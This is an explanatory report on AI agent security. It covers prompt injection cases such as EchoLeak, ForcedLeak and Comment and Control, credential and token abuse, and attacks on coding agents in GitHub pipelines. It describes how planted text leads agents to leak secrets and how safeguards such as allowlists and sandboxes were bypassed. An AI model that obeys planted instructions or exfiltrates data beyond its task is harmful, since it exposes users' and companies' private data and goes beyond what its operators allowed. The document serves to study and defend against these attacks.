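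Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency's assessment three days after disclosure recorded no exploitation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, calls the attack the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. "Weaponized" overstates what happened, since the only known theft was a demonstration by Aim's researchers.

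Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the less common kind of link and embedded images from outside content. This makes the theft harder but doesn't prevent the model from following an instruction in an email. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation in certain contexts. Where these apply, an outsider's instructions can't reach Copilot, but it may also miss relevant information.

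Copilot could not send email in this attack, and it barely fits OWASP's description of an agent. The data left through the window in which the employee read Copilot's answer. An agent that can send messages and call web services gives an attacker many more ways to get data out, so the attack would not need to be so elaborate.

### The lethal trifecta

A few days after Aim published EchoLeak, Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", described the general problem in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). He warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

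1. A model follows instructions in the text it receives and can't reliably tell who wrote them.
2. An agent that reads untrusted content may therefore follow an attacker's instructions.
3. If the agent can read private data, those instructions can make it fetch the data.
4. If the agent can communicate outward, they can make it send the data to the attacker.
5. No filter or training method stops every such instruction.
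6. An agent with all three capabilities can therefore leak private data, and the only reliable prevention is to remove one of them.

Step 1 depends on the fact that prompts have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Steps 3 and 4 need little argument, because they only describe what the agent's access permits. People disagree mostly about step 5, since a company with a perfect filter could keep all three capabilities. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker will keep looking for the other 5%.

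The argument shows that theft is possible, not that it is common. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, in which researchers had demonstrated the problem since April 2023. He notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws. But when a person connects several tools to one agent through MCP, no vendor checks the combination. One tool may read private files, another fetch web pages and a third send messages, and each may be sensible on its own.

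### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- (C) it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changes state" covers any lasting effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a new version of a program, so Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve what the agent does, or the developer must supervise it with some other reliable check.

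Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that could be hijacked by spam. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. For C, the assistant can write drafts that go out only to trusted recipients or after a person has read them. Each option makes the assistant less useful in a different way. An assistant that can't read messages from strangers is little help to a sales team, which would probably prefer to approve drafts.

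An agent can also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts by browsing the web without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses its ability to communicate externally. The web pages are still in the prompt after the switch, so if the developer restored external communication for the last step, instructions in one of those pages could still make the agent send out private data.

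### Two hard cases

A support agent might read customers' emails and be able to delete accounts, but run on a network that blocks all outgoing traffic. It lacks one part of the trifecta because it can't send data to a thief, but a planted instruction could still make it delete other people's accounts. Willison's argument covers only data theft, so a company that used it as a general safety test would wrongly approve this agent. The Rule of Two catches the problem because the agent reads untrusted text, has access to a sensitive system and can change it.

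If the agent handles the company's public price list instead of customer accounts, it seems to have only A and C, because nothing in the list is private. An attacker who sets every price to zero could still cost the company more than a leaked mailing list would. Meta expects an injection to have "no meaningful impact" with this combination, which is true of the test environment in its example but not of a price list. The company can fix this by treating anything expensive to damage as a sensitive system, but then someone has to judge what is expensive, and counting the agent's properties is no longer enough to apply the rule. Meta also states that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that passes may still delete the wrong thing without any attacker.

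The other hard case is an agent that reads only the company's own database. Even that database can contain untrusted input, because outsiders may have written some of the entries. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated an attack of this kind, which they named ForcedLeak, on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Willison describes it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of such cases.

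Many companies collect potential customers' details through a web form, and Salesforce can save each entry in the sales database as a lead. The researchers put instructions into such a form. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent collected the email addresses of the company's leads and put them into an image URL. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one domain on the list had lapsed. The researchers registered it, and the leads' details appeared in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a mechanism to stop its agents generating links to untrusted domains.

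The text was untrustworthy because of who wrote it, and moving it into an internal database didn't change that. The same is true of files that employees supply. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, released new agents in the same month. A researcher showed that white text on a white PDF page could make one of them send out client names and revenue figures through a web search. Meta accounts for this risk in its example of an internal coding agent by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it.

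A support agent can't filter out customers' messages, since reading them is its job. The company can have staff send the replies, or it can limit which records the agent can look up. If the agent can look up only the record of the customer who wrote the message, and the company has verified who that is, an attacker who plants an instruction can get little more than their own order history. This resembles Hardy's remedy, because the agent uses the customer's authority to carry out the customer's request. It works for support because each conversation concerns one customer, but it would not have helped the Salesforce agent, whose users want to compare hundreds of leads.

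### Closing the exits

Willison considers outward communication the easiest of the three capabilities to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, applies the same idea by limiting the outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model and affect its answers. The company's head of security recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and accepts that it reduces functionality. Willison likes the design because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

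Developers often overlook an exit, however. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both used a domain on an approved list, and the same kind of mistake recurred in 2026:

- In January, researchers at Prompt Armor found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data to only a few domains, but one was Anthropic's own file service. An attacker could have the agent upload a user's files there, into the attacker's account.
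- In May, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, which sounds harmless. But those messages could contain images from outside sites, and opening one could leak links for downloading the user's files.
- In July, a researcher got past the rule that Claude's chat assistant could visit only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. The researcher built a site with a link for every letter, and the assistant spelled out the user's name, city and employer by following them. Anthropic removed the ability to follow such links.

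All three were demonstrations, like EchoLeak. They weaken the claim that removing one capability is a reliable defence, because a developer may wrongly believe that data has no way out. But this kind of failure is easier to fix than a filter's. An attacker can always try new wording on a filter, but no wording could reopen this route once Anthropic stopped its assistant from following those links.

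### How often attacks succeed

The newest measurements most strongly challenge step 5 of Willison's argument. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested models in Claude Code and Codex with 72 indirect injection scenarios. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation but had not seen the scenarios. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which replaces constant requests for the user's approval with automatic checks.

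This is a large improvement on the tests of older models, in which at least half of the attacks succeeded, but 720 failed attacks don't prove that the success rate is zero. The true rate could be one in a million, but the test can't exclude rates up to about 0.42% with the usual 95% confidence, because at that rate 720 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. This limit assumes that the attempts were independent. There were ten attempts for every scenario, and if attempts within a scenario tend to fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent trials and the limit rises to about 4%.

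Small differences at this level matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

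The top row is a filter that catches 95% of attacks, and it shows why Willison calls that a failing grade. The table overstates the risk from an attacker who sends the same email a thousand times, because a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again, and the company may block the sender. The risk is higher than the table shows if the attacker buys the same product, practises on it in private and sends only the version that works. An attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit could also send one email to each of a thousand companies, which at a 0.4% success rate would produce about four victims.

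Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result and doubts that auto mode could handle every attack. One example is a malicious software package with instructions for developers to run a helper program before testing, which then steals whatever data it can find. An agent that follows those instructions is doing what its user asked, so even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data might run the program. The tests also covered coding agents, and their results may not apply to a sales or support agent that has different tools and handles other people's mail.

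For a company with customer data, the size of a single theft matters as much as the success rate. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and that each has a 0.01% chance of success, which is far lower than the test could establish. The company should expect one success every ten years. If the agent can read 200,000 customer records and a successful attacker takes them all, the average loss is 20,000 records a year. Limiting the agent to one record per conversation would reduce the average loss to one record every ten years.

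## Inherited, cached and stolen credentials

Limiting a support agent to one customer record per conversation works only while the agent has no other access. But an agent can receive tokens from another agent or keep them after a job ends, and a thief can copy tokens and use them without going through the agent. OWASP groups these failures under Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), which Sotiropoulos sums up as an agent inheriting "more authority than it should have".

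### How ASI03 differs from T3 and T9

ASI03 combines several threats from OWASP's longer taxonomy, mainly privilege compromise (T3) and identity spoofing (T9). In T3, an attacker exploits poorly set or managed permissions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker manipulates an agent into taking temporary administrator rights, supposedly for troubleshooting, and then uses a configuration error to keep them.

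In T9, the attacker pretends to be a particular agent or user. Version 1.1 of the taxonomy extended T9 to cover theft of an agent's permanent identity. In OWASP's example, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived API token in badly configured cloud storage and uses the company's services in the agent's name until somebody revokes the token. Guardrails on the agent's conversations don't stop this attack, because the attacker never has to send the agent a message.

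T3 and T9 differ in who makes the request. If the invented company's coding agent uses its token to change the payroll code, which has nothing to do with its work, the threat is T3, because the agent made the request itself and its permissions were too broad. If a thief copies the token and makes the same change from a laptop, the threat is T9, even though GitHub receives an identical request. Replacing the token would shut out the thief but leave the agent's permissions as broad as before. A token with narrower permissions would help in both cases.

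Some of OWASP's scenarios cross this boundary. The taxonomy's T3 scenarios include a rogue agent that runs on inherited credentials, although that agent is also an impostor. Its T9 scenarios include an email assistant that is tricked by planted text into sending malicious messages in its user's name, which is closer to goal hijacking. ASI03 covers both threats, which avoids some of these arguments about classification. It also covers accidents, such as the unintended spread of tokens between agents that Sotiropoulos describes.

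### The five patterns

PointGuard AI lists five common patterns of ASI03.

In un-scoped privilege inheritance, a manager agent gives a worker agent all of its own access. Programmers can easily cause this by starting the worker with a copy of everything the manager has. If the invented company's manager agent can deploy software and read the customer database, so can a worker that only has to correct spelling on the invoice page. An attacker whose planted text reaches the worker can then use the manager's access.

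Memory-based privilege retention means that credentials from one job remain available in the next. *Identity and privilege abuse*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, illustrates this with an invented health-tech company. An operations agent manages access to cloud resources and caches its credentials so that long jobs can continue without repeated prompts. Nobody clears the cache when the job ends. A data scientist later asks a charting agent to show "anything interesting" in the operations agent's memory, and the charting agent returns secrets from the earlier session.

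The same story includes cross-agent trust exploitation, in which an agent with few privileges gets a more privileged one to act for it. Before looking for secrets, the data scientist asks the charting agent to request a temporary cloud role for a data pipeline. The operations agent trusts all messages from other internal agents, so it creates a role with elevated access and sends back the credentials. The data scientist then uses the role to read the HR database. The operations agent is a confused deputy, and the charting agent needed no powerful credential of its own.

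Snyk recommends checking every privileged action against the rights of the person who first asked. For this to work, every agent has to pass on that person's identity with the request, in a form that the agents can't alter. Otherwise the check may rely on what the charting agent reports about who asked. OWASP describes a related attack in which a request goes back and forth between two agents until one grants it, assuming the other has already checked it.

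Programmers call the fourth pattern "time of check to time of use". An agent checks at nine in the morning that an employee may read the sales records, and starts a report that will take six hours. At ten the employee moves to another department and loses that access. The agent is still reading sales records at two in the afternoon, because it checked only once. Ordinary programs can have the same fault, but the gap between check and use is often a fraction of a second. Checking again before each tool call would close most of the agent's gap, but would require many more requests.

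Finally, in synthetic identity injection, an attacker registers a false agent that other agents accept. PointGuard AI's example is an agent called "Admin Helper". If agents decide which other agents to trust by reading names and descriptions, an official-sounding name may be enough to get their help. A company can require agents to prove their identity cryptographically, but Sotiropoulos describes the naming and trust systems for agents as "emerging but immature".

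### A GitHub token in the wrong agent

In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant's GitHub token leaks to a weaker agent, an orchestration agent that distributes work among other agents. The orchestration agent then makes a private repository public, or deletes it, at an attacker's request. GitHub can't detect that the token has moved between agents, because an ordinary token works for whoever presents it.

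The mistake happens during the handover. Sotiropoulos says the usual cause is that agents reuse credentials from their context, memory or tool output, even when nobody meant to pass those credentials on. Suppose the coding assistant ran a command that printed its settings, including the token. If the harness then sends the whole conversation to the next agent as background, the token goes too. A harness that attaches the token only when it contacts GitHub avoids this leak, but that doesn't help if the two agents run under the same account on the same machine and can read the same files.

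If the orchestration agent accepts requests from anyone in the company, the attacker might need only a plain instruction, without hidden text or clever wording. Training the agent to recognise prompt injection would then achieve little, since the message is an ordinary request from someone who lacks the right to make it.

The company could make the repository private again within minutes, but anyone who had copied it would still have the copy. If the code contained passwords, the company would have to replace them.

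### The attribution gap

A company investigating an incident like this would find the actions logged under the coding assistant in GitHub, because the orchestration agent used the assistant's token. If the assistant had been running on a developer's personal token, the actions would be logged under the developer's name.

PointGuard AI calls this the attribution gap, which occurs when an agent has no governed identity of its own. If a log entry records only the developer's account, the developer may have made the change by hand or asked the agent to make it, the agent may have misunderstood a request or followed planted text, or a thief may have copied the token. If the service also records which token it accepted, investigators can distinguish use of the agent's token from a developer's website login, but they still can't tell whether the agent or a thief used the token.

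If the company has kept the harness's record of tool calls, that record can often show whether the agent made a change on GitHub. A change with no matching tool call suggests that somebody used the token elsewhere. Without such records, the developer may get the blame. In one of OWASP's T9 scenarios, an attacker exploits this by acting under another person's identity.

A developer can give an agent a fine-grained token for one repository, even if the log then shows the developer's name, so PointGuard AI goes too far in saying that the gap makes true least privilege impossible. But when the agent uses the developer's own login, the company can't forbid it anything that the developer must be able to do. Giving all employees' agents one shared account creates the opposite problem, because the log then shows that an agent acted but not which employee asked it to.

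### Default access in Codex and Vertex AI

Security researchers published two cases in spring 2026 in which a major provider's default settings gave an agent more access than many tasks needed.

OpenAI's Codex can run a coding task in an isolated cloud container, which first copies the user's repository from GitHub using a short-lived OAuth token. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, these tokens carry high permissions by default so that the agent can act on the user's behalf. Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, disclosed a way to steal them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) gives the date of the disclosure as 30 March.

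The attack hid a command in the name of a branch. Codex put that name into a shell command without removing characters that have a special meaning to the shell, so an attacker who could create a branch in a shared repository could make the container run the hidden command while copying the code. The researchers' command sent the token to their own server. GitHub doesn't allow spaces in branch names, so they used a shell variable that turns into a space when the command runs. They also added 94 blank characters that GitHub does allow, which pushed the command out of sight, so a user looking at Codex saw only "main", the usual name for a project's principal branch.

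The shell ran the command before the model started work, so the model made no mistake. This was command injection, which is similar to SQL injection, and programmers know how to fix it. SC Media reports that BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the flaw in December 2025, that the first fixes followed within a week, and that OpenAI finished fixing it in January. OpenAI rated the flaw critical, and its fixes included token controls as well as better handling of branch names, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools': Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex*.

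The token's short lifetime gave less protection than it seemed to. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* describes how the researchers automated the attack across several users of one repository. A script can steal a token and use it within seconds, so even a few minutes may be enough to copy a company's private code. The script could have copied much less if the token had been limited to that repository.

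The other case concerns Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents. An agent deployed there ran by default under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what that account could access. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that requested the account's credentials from Google's metadata service, which supplies credentials to programs running in Google's cloud. The service returned a working token.

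With this token, the researchers could list and read every file in the customer project's Google Cloud storage buckets. A company that built an agent to answer questions about one product manual would have given it access to any contracts or payroll files stored in the same project. The token also let the researchers download private software images belonging to Google.

The researchers couldn't open one restricted bucket whose name they had found, and Google told them that the account couldn't alter Google's production images. The token's OAuth scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't edit those scopes. But Google also requires a separate permission for each of these services, which it didn't grant by default. The agent therefore had the access it needed to read the stored files, but not the mail. Unit 42 still considers the broad scopes a weakness, which is reasonable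 because they wouldn't stop the agent from using the mail permission if an administrator later granted it by mistake.

The researchers installed the malicious agent themselves. A real attacker would have to get a company to deploy one, perhaps by sharing it as a free, ready-made assistant, or find a way to make an existing agent request the credentials. The attack is therefore harder than the report's title suggests, though downloading someone else's agent is not unusual.

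Google has since changed the deployment process the researchers used and revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI relies on. It advises customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. XM Cyber, another security company, separately found two ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over Vertex AI's service agents. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". That may be accurate, but it is a poor defence of the default, because customers who don't know about the account have no reason to replace it.

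### The Salesloft Drift theft

The Codex and Vertex AI cases were demonstrations, but in August 2025 criminals used tokens belonging to an AI chatbot's integration to steal customer data from hundreds of companies.

The chatbot was Drift, which the sales software company Salesloft had bought the year before. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, to track their dealings with customers. Each connection depended on an OAuth token, and Drift stored its customers' tokens in its own Amazon cloud environment.

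The attack began at Salesloft. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage, based on Google's investigation. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to log in to many companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each system, then exported them in bulk. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. SecurityWeek puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700.

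The attacker bypassed Drift's chatbot and sent queries straight to Salesforce, using valid tokens from an application that Salesforce's customers had approved. Because no model took part, making the chatbot resistant to prompt injection would not have protected any records, and neither would input filters, better training or a sandbox around it. OWASP added this kind of theft to T9.

Whether this counts as an AI incident is debatable, because the same thing could have happened to a calendar tool or a mailing-list service with the same access. It still matters to a company deciding whether to connect an agent. The security of its customer data would depend on how well the agent's supplier guards the tokens, and one supplier may hold tokens for hundreds of companies.

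The scope of the tokens affected how much data the attacker could reach. The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift. In Salesforce, by contrast, the tokens gave access to whole collections of records. A chatbot that books sales meetings probably needs to look up contacts, but it seems to have no need to export thousands of old support cases.

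Those cases were valuable because customers paste credentials into them. Google's investigators concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials, and saw them target passwords, Amazon access keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched its stolen data and found 104 API tokens for its services. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which ended the access to Salesforce but did not disable the passwords and keys in the stolen files.

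### Secrets in code and agent configuration files

Attackers can often find credentials without breaking in, because developers publish them by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The company found about 11 million in 2021. A secret here is a password, key or token written into code, and a commit is a saved set of changes to code.

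GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, but its method is fairly clear. It scans public commits as they appear. According to its GitHub page, the company's software for private code has more than 500 detectors and can test whether a credential still works. The headline figure is the number of secrets the company detected, many of which may have expired or never protected anything important.

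The growth in published secrets also looks less dramatic because it came mainly from developers publishing much more code. According to GitGuardian's press release, public commits rose by 43% over the same year. If secrets rose by 34%, the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%, since 1.34 ÷ 1.43 is roughly 0.94.

Coding agents account for some of that extra code, and their commits seem to leak credentials more often than average. A daily.dev summary of the report gives a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against a baseline of 1.5%. This doesn't prove that the agent caused the difference, because people who use it may start more new projects or connect their programs to more outside services that need keys. A fair test would compare similar projects by similar developers with and without the agent.

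Agents also need their own credentials, and these leak too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. WyldCode, a blog that covers GitGuardian's report, adds that 2,117 of them, or about 9%, were valid. Some setup instructions have developers put an API key directly into the file, and a developer who later uploads the whole project folder publishes the key with it.

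GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP files and about 1,200 times as many in public commits. It also found 1,275,105 keys for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. But the MCP figure includes only files that developers made public, and most companies keep their agent configuration on laptops and private servers, which GitGuardian's public scan doesn't cover.

GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, perhaps because developers worry less about code that outsiders can't read. An agent with access to 40 private repositories may therefore find passwords in several of them, and could use those passwords to reach systems that nobody meant it to access. An agent that reads workplace messages poses the same risk, because 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

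The owner of a leaked secret has to revoke it at the service that issued it. Deleting it from the file isn't enough, because the repository's history keeps the old version and someone may already have copied it. According to the daily.dev summary, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026. One likely reason is that teams no longer know which programs use an old key and don't want to break one by revoking it.

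## Repository tokens, build pipelines and third-party tools

A build pipeline often holds many credentials, such as a repository token, a cloud role, a token for publishing the finished software and keys for several outside services. On a public GitHub repository, anyone with an account can usually send text into that pipeline by opening an issue or a pull request. An issue reports a bug or asks for a feature, and a pull request proposes a change to the code. Many projects now have a coding agent read both.

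### From a public post to a secret

In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline system, a workflow file in the repository lists jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue. When one of these events occurs, GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, and gives it whatever the workflow needs. Microsoft (2026) explains that this can include cloud credentials, publishing tokens and keys for other companies' services. In a job with an agent, the model chooses some of the commands that run on the runner.

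An attack on such a job usually follows this path:

1. A stranger posts an issue or pull request containing a planted instruction.
2. The post starts a workflow, which copies the text into the agent's prompt.
3. The model follows the instruction and calls a tool, for example to read a file.
4. The tool runs on the machine that holds the secrets and returns one of them.
5. The agent puts the secret in a public comment or log, where the stranger reads it.

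The attacker needs no access to the company's systems. The agent may also act without anyone's approval. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that Claude Code shows no trust dialog when it runs through Anthropic's official GitHub Action.

GitHub normally withholds secrets from a job that starts when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a repository. But *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that most agent integrations use a different trigger, which does supply secrets. Comments can also start jobs that have access to secrets.

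### The GitHub MCP exploit

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that a public issue could expose private code even without a pipeline. In the setup described, a user had connected the Claude Desktop app to their GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. At first, the attacker could only open an issue on the public repository.

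The researchers planted instructions in such an issue, and the user asked the agent to look at the project's open issues. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the planted text and copied information from the private repositories into a public pull request. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped this. Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" instead. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation helps only if the user checks the details every time, which is a burden when an agent makes many calls.

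GitHub's server had no bug to fix, because it had correctly carried out requests that the user's token allowed. Invariant Labs recommended narrower access and limiting an agent to one repository per session. This limit would have stopped the attack, since the agent had already opened the public repository, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories. Invariant Labs sells a product that can enforce the limit. Another proposal was to show the agent only text from people who can already change the code. DevClass calls this crude, because it would hide many useful bug reports written by outsiders.

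In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. The scan can detect tokens in formats it recognises, but not other sensitive data such as salaries.

Much the same attack worked the following year on GitHub's own agent product, Agentic Workflows. *GitLost* (Levi) describes how researchers at Noma Security posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and got data from its private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the vulnerable agents could read repositories across the whole organisation and posted the private data as public comments. Nobody has confirmed a real attack of this kind. An agent with access to only the public repository could not have exposed the private data.

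### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he named "Comment and Control", which targeted three vendors' agents in GitHub Actions. He had worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attacker started with the ability to post on a repository. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

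| Agent | Where the planted text was | What the researchers reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | Credentials, which the agent published as a security finding or in a log | Blocked one tool and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | An issue's title and comments | A full API key | Added warnings to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
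| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | A hidden comment in an issue | Secrets in the agent's environment | Called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

The Copilot attack required someone on the project to assign the issue to the agent. The other two started automatically.

None of these responses removed the underlying problem. Google's warnings work only if the model obeys them, and the Gemini agent kept the same tools. Guan criticised Anthropic for blocking one tool instead of allowing only the tools a security review needs. He expects a different payload to get past the fix, though he did not attempt a full bypass. GitHub was the most candid, but it left customers to deal with the limitation themselves.

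On 29 April, Microsoft's researchers told Anthropic about another attack route. The Claude Code Action ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from their environment, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the process that held the API key. In a test workflow, planted text made the agent use that tool to read the key. They also disguised the request and the key, so neither the model's safety training nor GitHub's secret scanner stopped the leak. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant system files on 5 May.

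### The Black Hat findings

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented the broadest set of these attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He tested each vendor's coding agent in the vendor's own repository, with default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's configuration. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue was enough to start an attack.

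Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's repository, each after the company had patched the previous one. Claude Code ran 23 checks on shell commands, but the checks treated one Git option as harmless text when Git would interpret it as the location of a program to run. Meged could use this to run any code and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, he extracted secrets through reading commands that needed no approval. Finally, he used Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. SC Media explains that the agent encoded the data in its requests to a repository there, which exposed it through the public download counters. Anthropic issued several patches and registered the problem in the public vulnerability database.

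Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but those commands could still read the environment of the program that started them. An attacker could steal credentials this way and might then have tampered with software that Google distributes. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned Gemini CLI's trust rules for runs with no person present, which may require changes to existing setups.

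OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in a shared workspace. In the first run, an attacker could get the agent to write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions. The second run had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted. Witts writes that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' repositories, but Underhill mentions only lasting control over the agent in the case of Codex. OpenAI split the two runs into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. Companies that copied the old workflow may still be vulnerable.

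Meged attributes all of these flaws to the same mistake, in which one part of the product marks something as safe and a later part uses it with more power. Help Net Security describes a similar problem in Cursor, another coding tool. Cursor ran commands on an approved list without asking the user, and an attacker who altered the agent's environment could make one of them run something harmful. The list made the attack easier because the user never got a chance to refuse.

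The vendors have patched everything that Meged reported. OpenAI's separate jobs and Google's redesign seem more likely to last than a ban on one more command, because they don't require anyone to predict the next attack. Newer models also follow planted text much less often, which would stop many of these attacks at the third step. That improvement would not help when a harness runs unsafe code after the model has made a reasonable request.

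### Attacks outside the laboratory

The cases so far were demonstrations, but criminals have also used the method. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* reports that in February 2026 an attacker compromised a workflow at Cline, a coding agent project, that used Anthropic's GitHub Action. The attacker stole a token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and published a version of Cline containing an unauthorised agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. This account is third-hand, since trackr.live cites The Hacker News, which cites the researcher RyotaK.

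Microsoft has also observed injection attempts in public repositories that use agents from several vendors. In one attempt, an issue disguised as a feature request led a bot to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change. If someone had accepted the change, the page would have stolen visitors' session tokens, which keep people logged in. The target was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was rehearsing.

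A pipeline can be unsafe even without an agent. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments sent to 61 public repositories. Most of the posts appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. They targeted ordinary workflows that paste a stranger's text directly into shell code, and the security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. A developer can fix such a workflow by passing the text as data, but that fix doesn't work for an agent that has to interpret the text.

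### Agentic supply chain risk

An attacker can also get into a pipeline through the software it downloads. A dependency is a package that a program relies on, and malicious dependencies are an old problem. A company normally chooses its dependencies when it builds the program, so it can list them, lock their versions and scan their code.

Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers this risk and also applies to components that an agent loads while running. If a tool runs on someone else's server, its owner can change what it does between two calls without the company using it installing anything new. The tool's description also goes into the agent's prompt, so an attacker who controls the description can steer the agent with ordinary sentences, leaving no malicious code for a scanner to find. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that coding agents can install packages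 on their own, often with the developer's full permissions, so the agent may even choose the component itself.

The GitHub MCP exploit is a poor example of ASI04, although OWASP uses it as one. Invariant Labs stressed that the attack worked even though the tools were trustworthy, because the hostile text came from a GitHub issue. A much better example appeared in September 2025, three months before OWASP published the list.

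Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, publishes an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents use it. Somebody copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi Security, which discovered the fraud, the first fifteen versions worked properly and developers recommended the package to colleagues. The next version added a line that blind-copied every email to the publisher. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September and notes that the emails could include invoices and password reset links.

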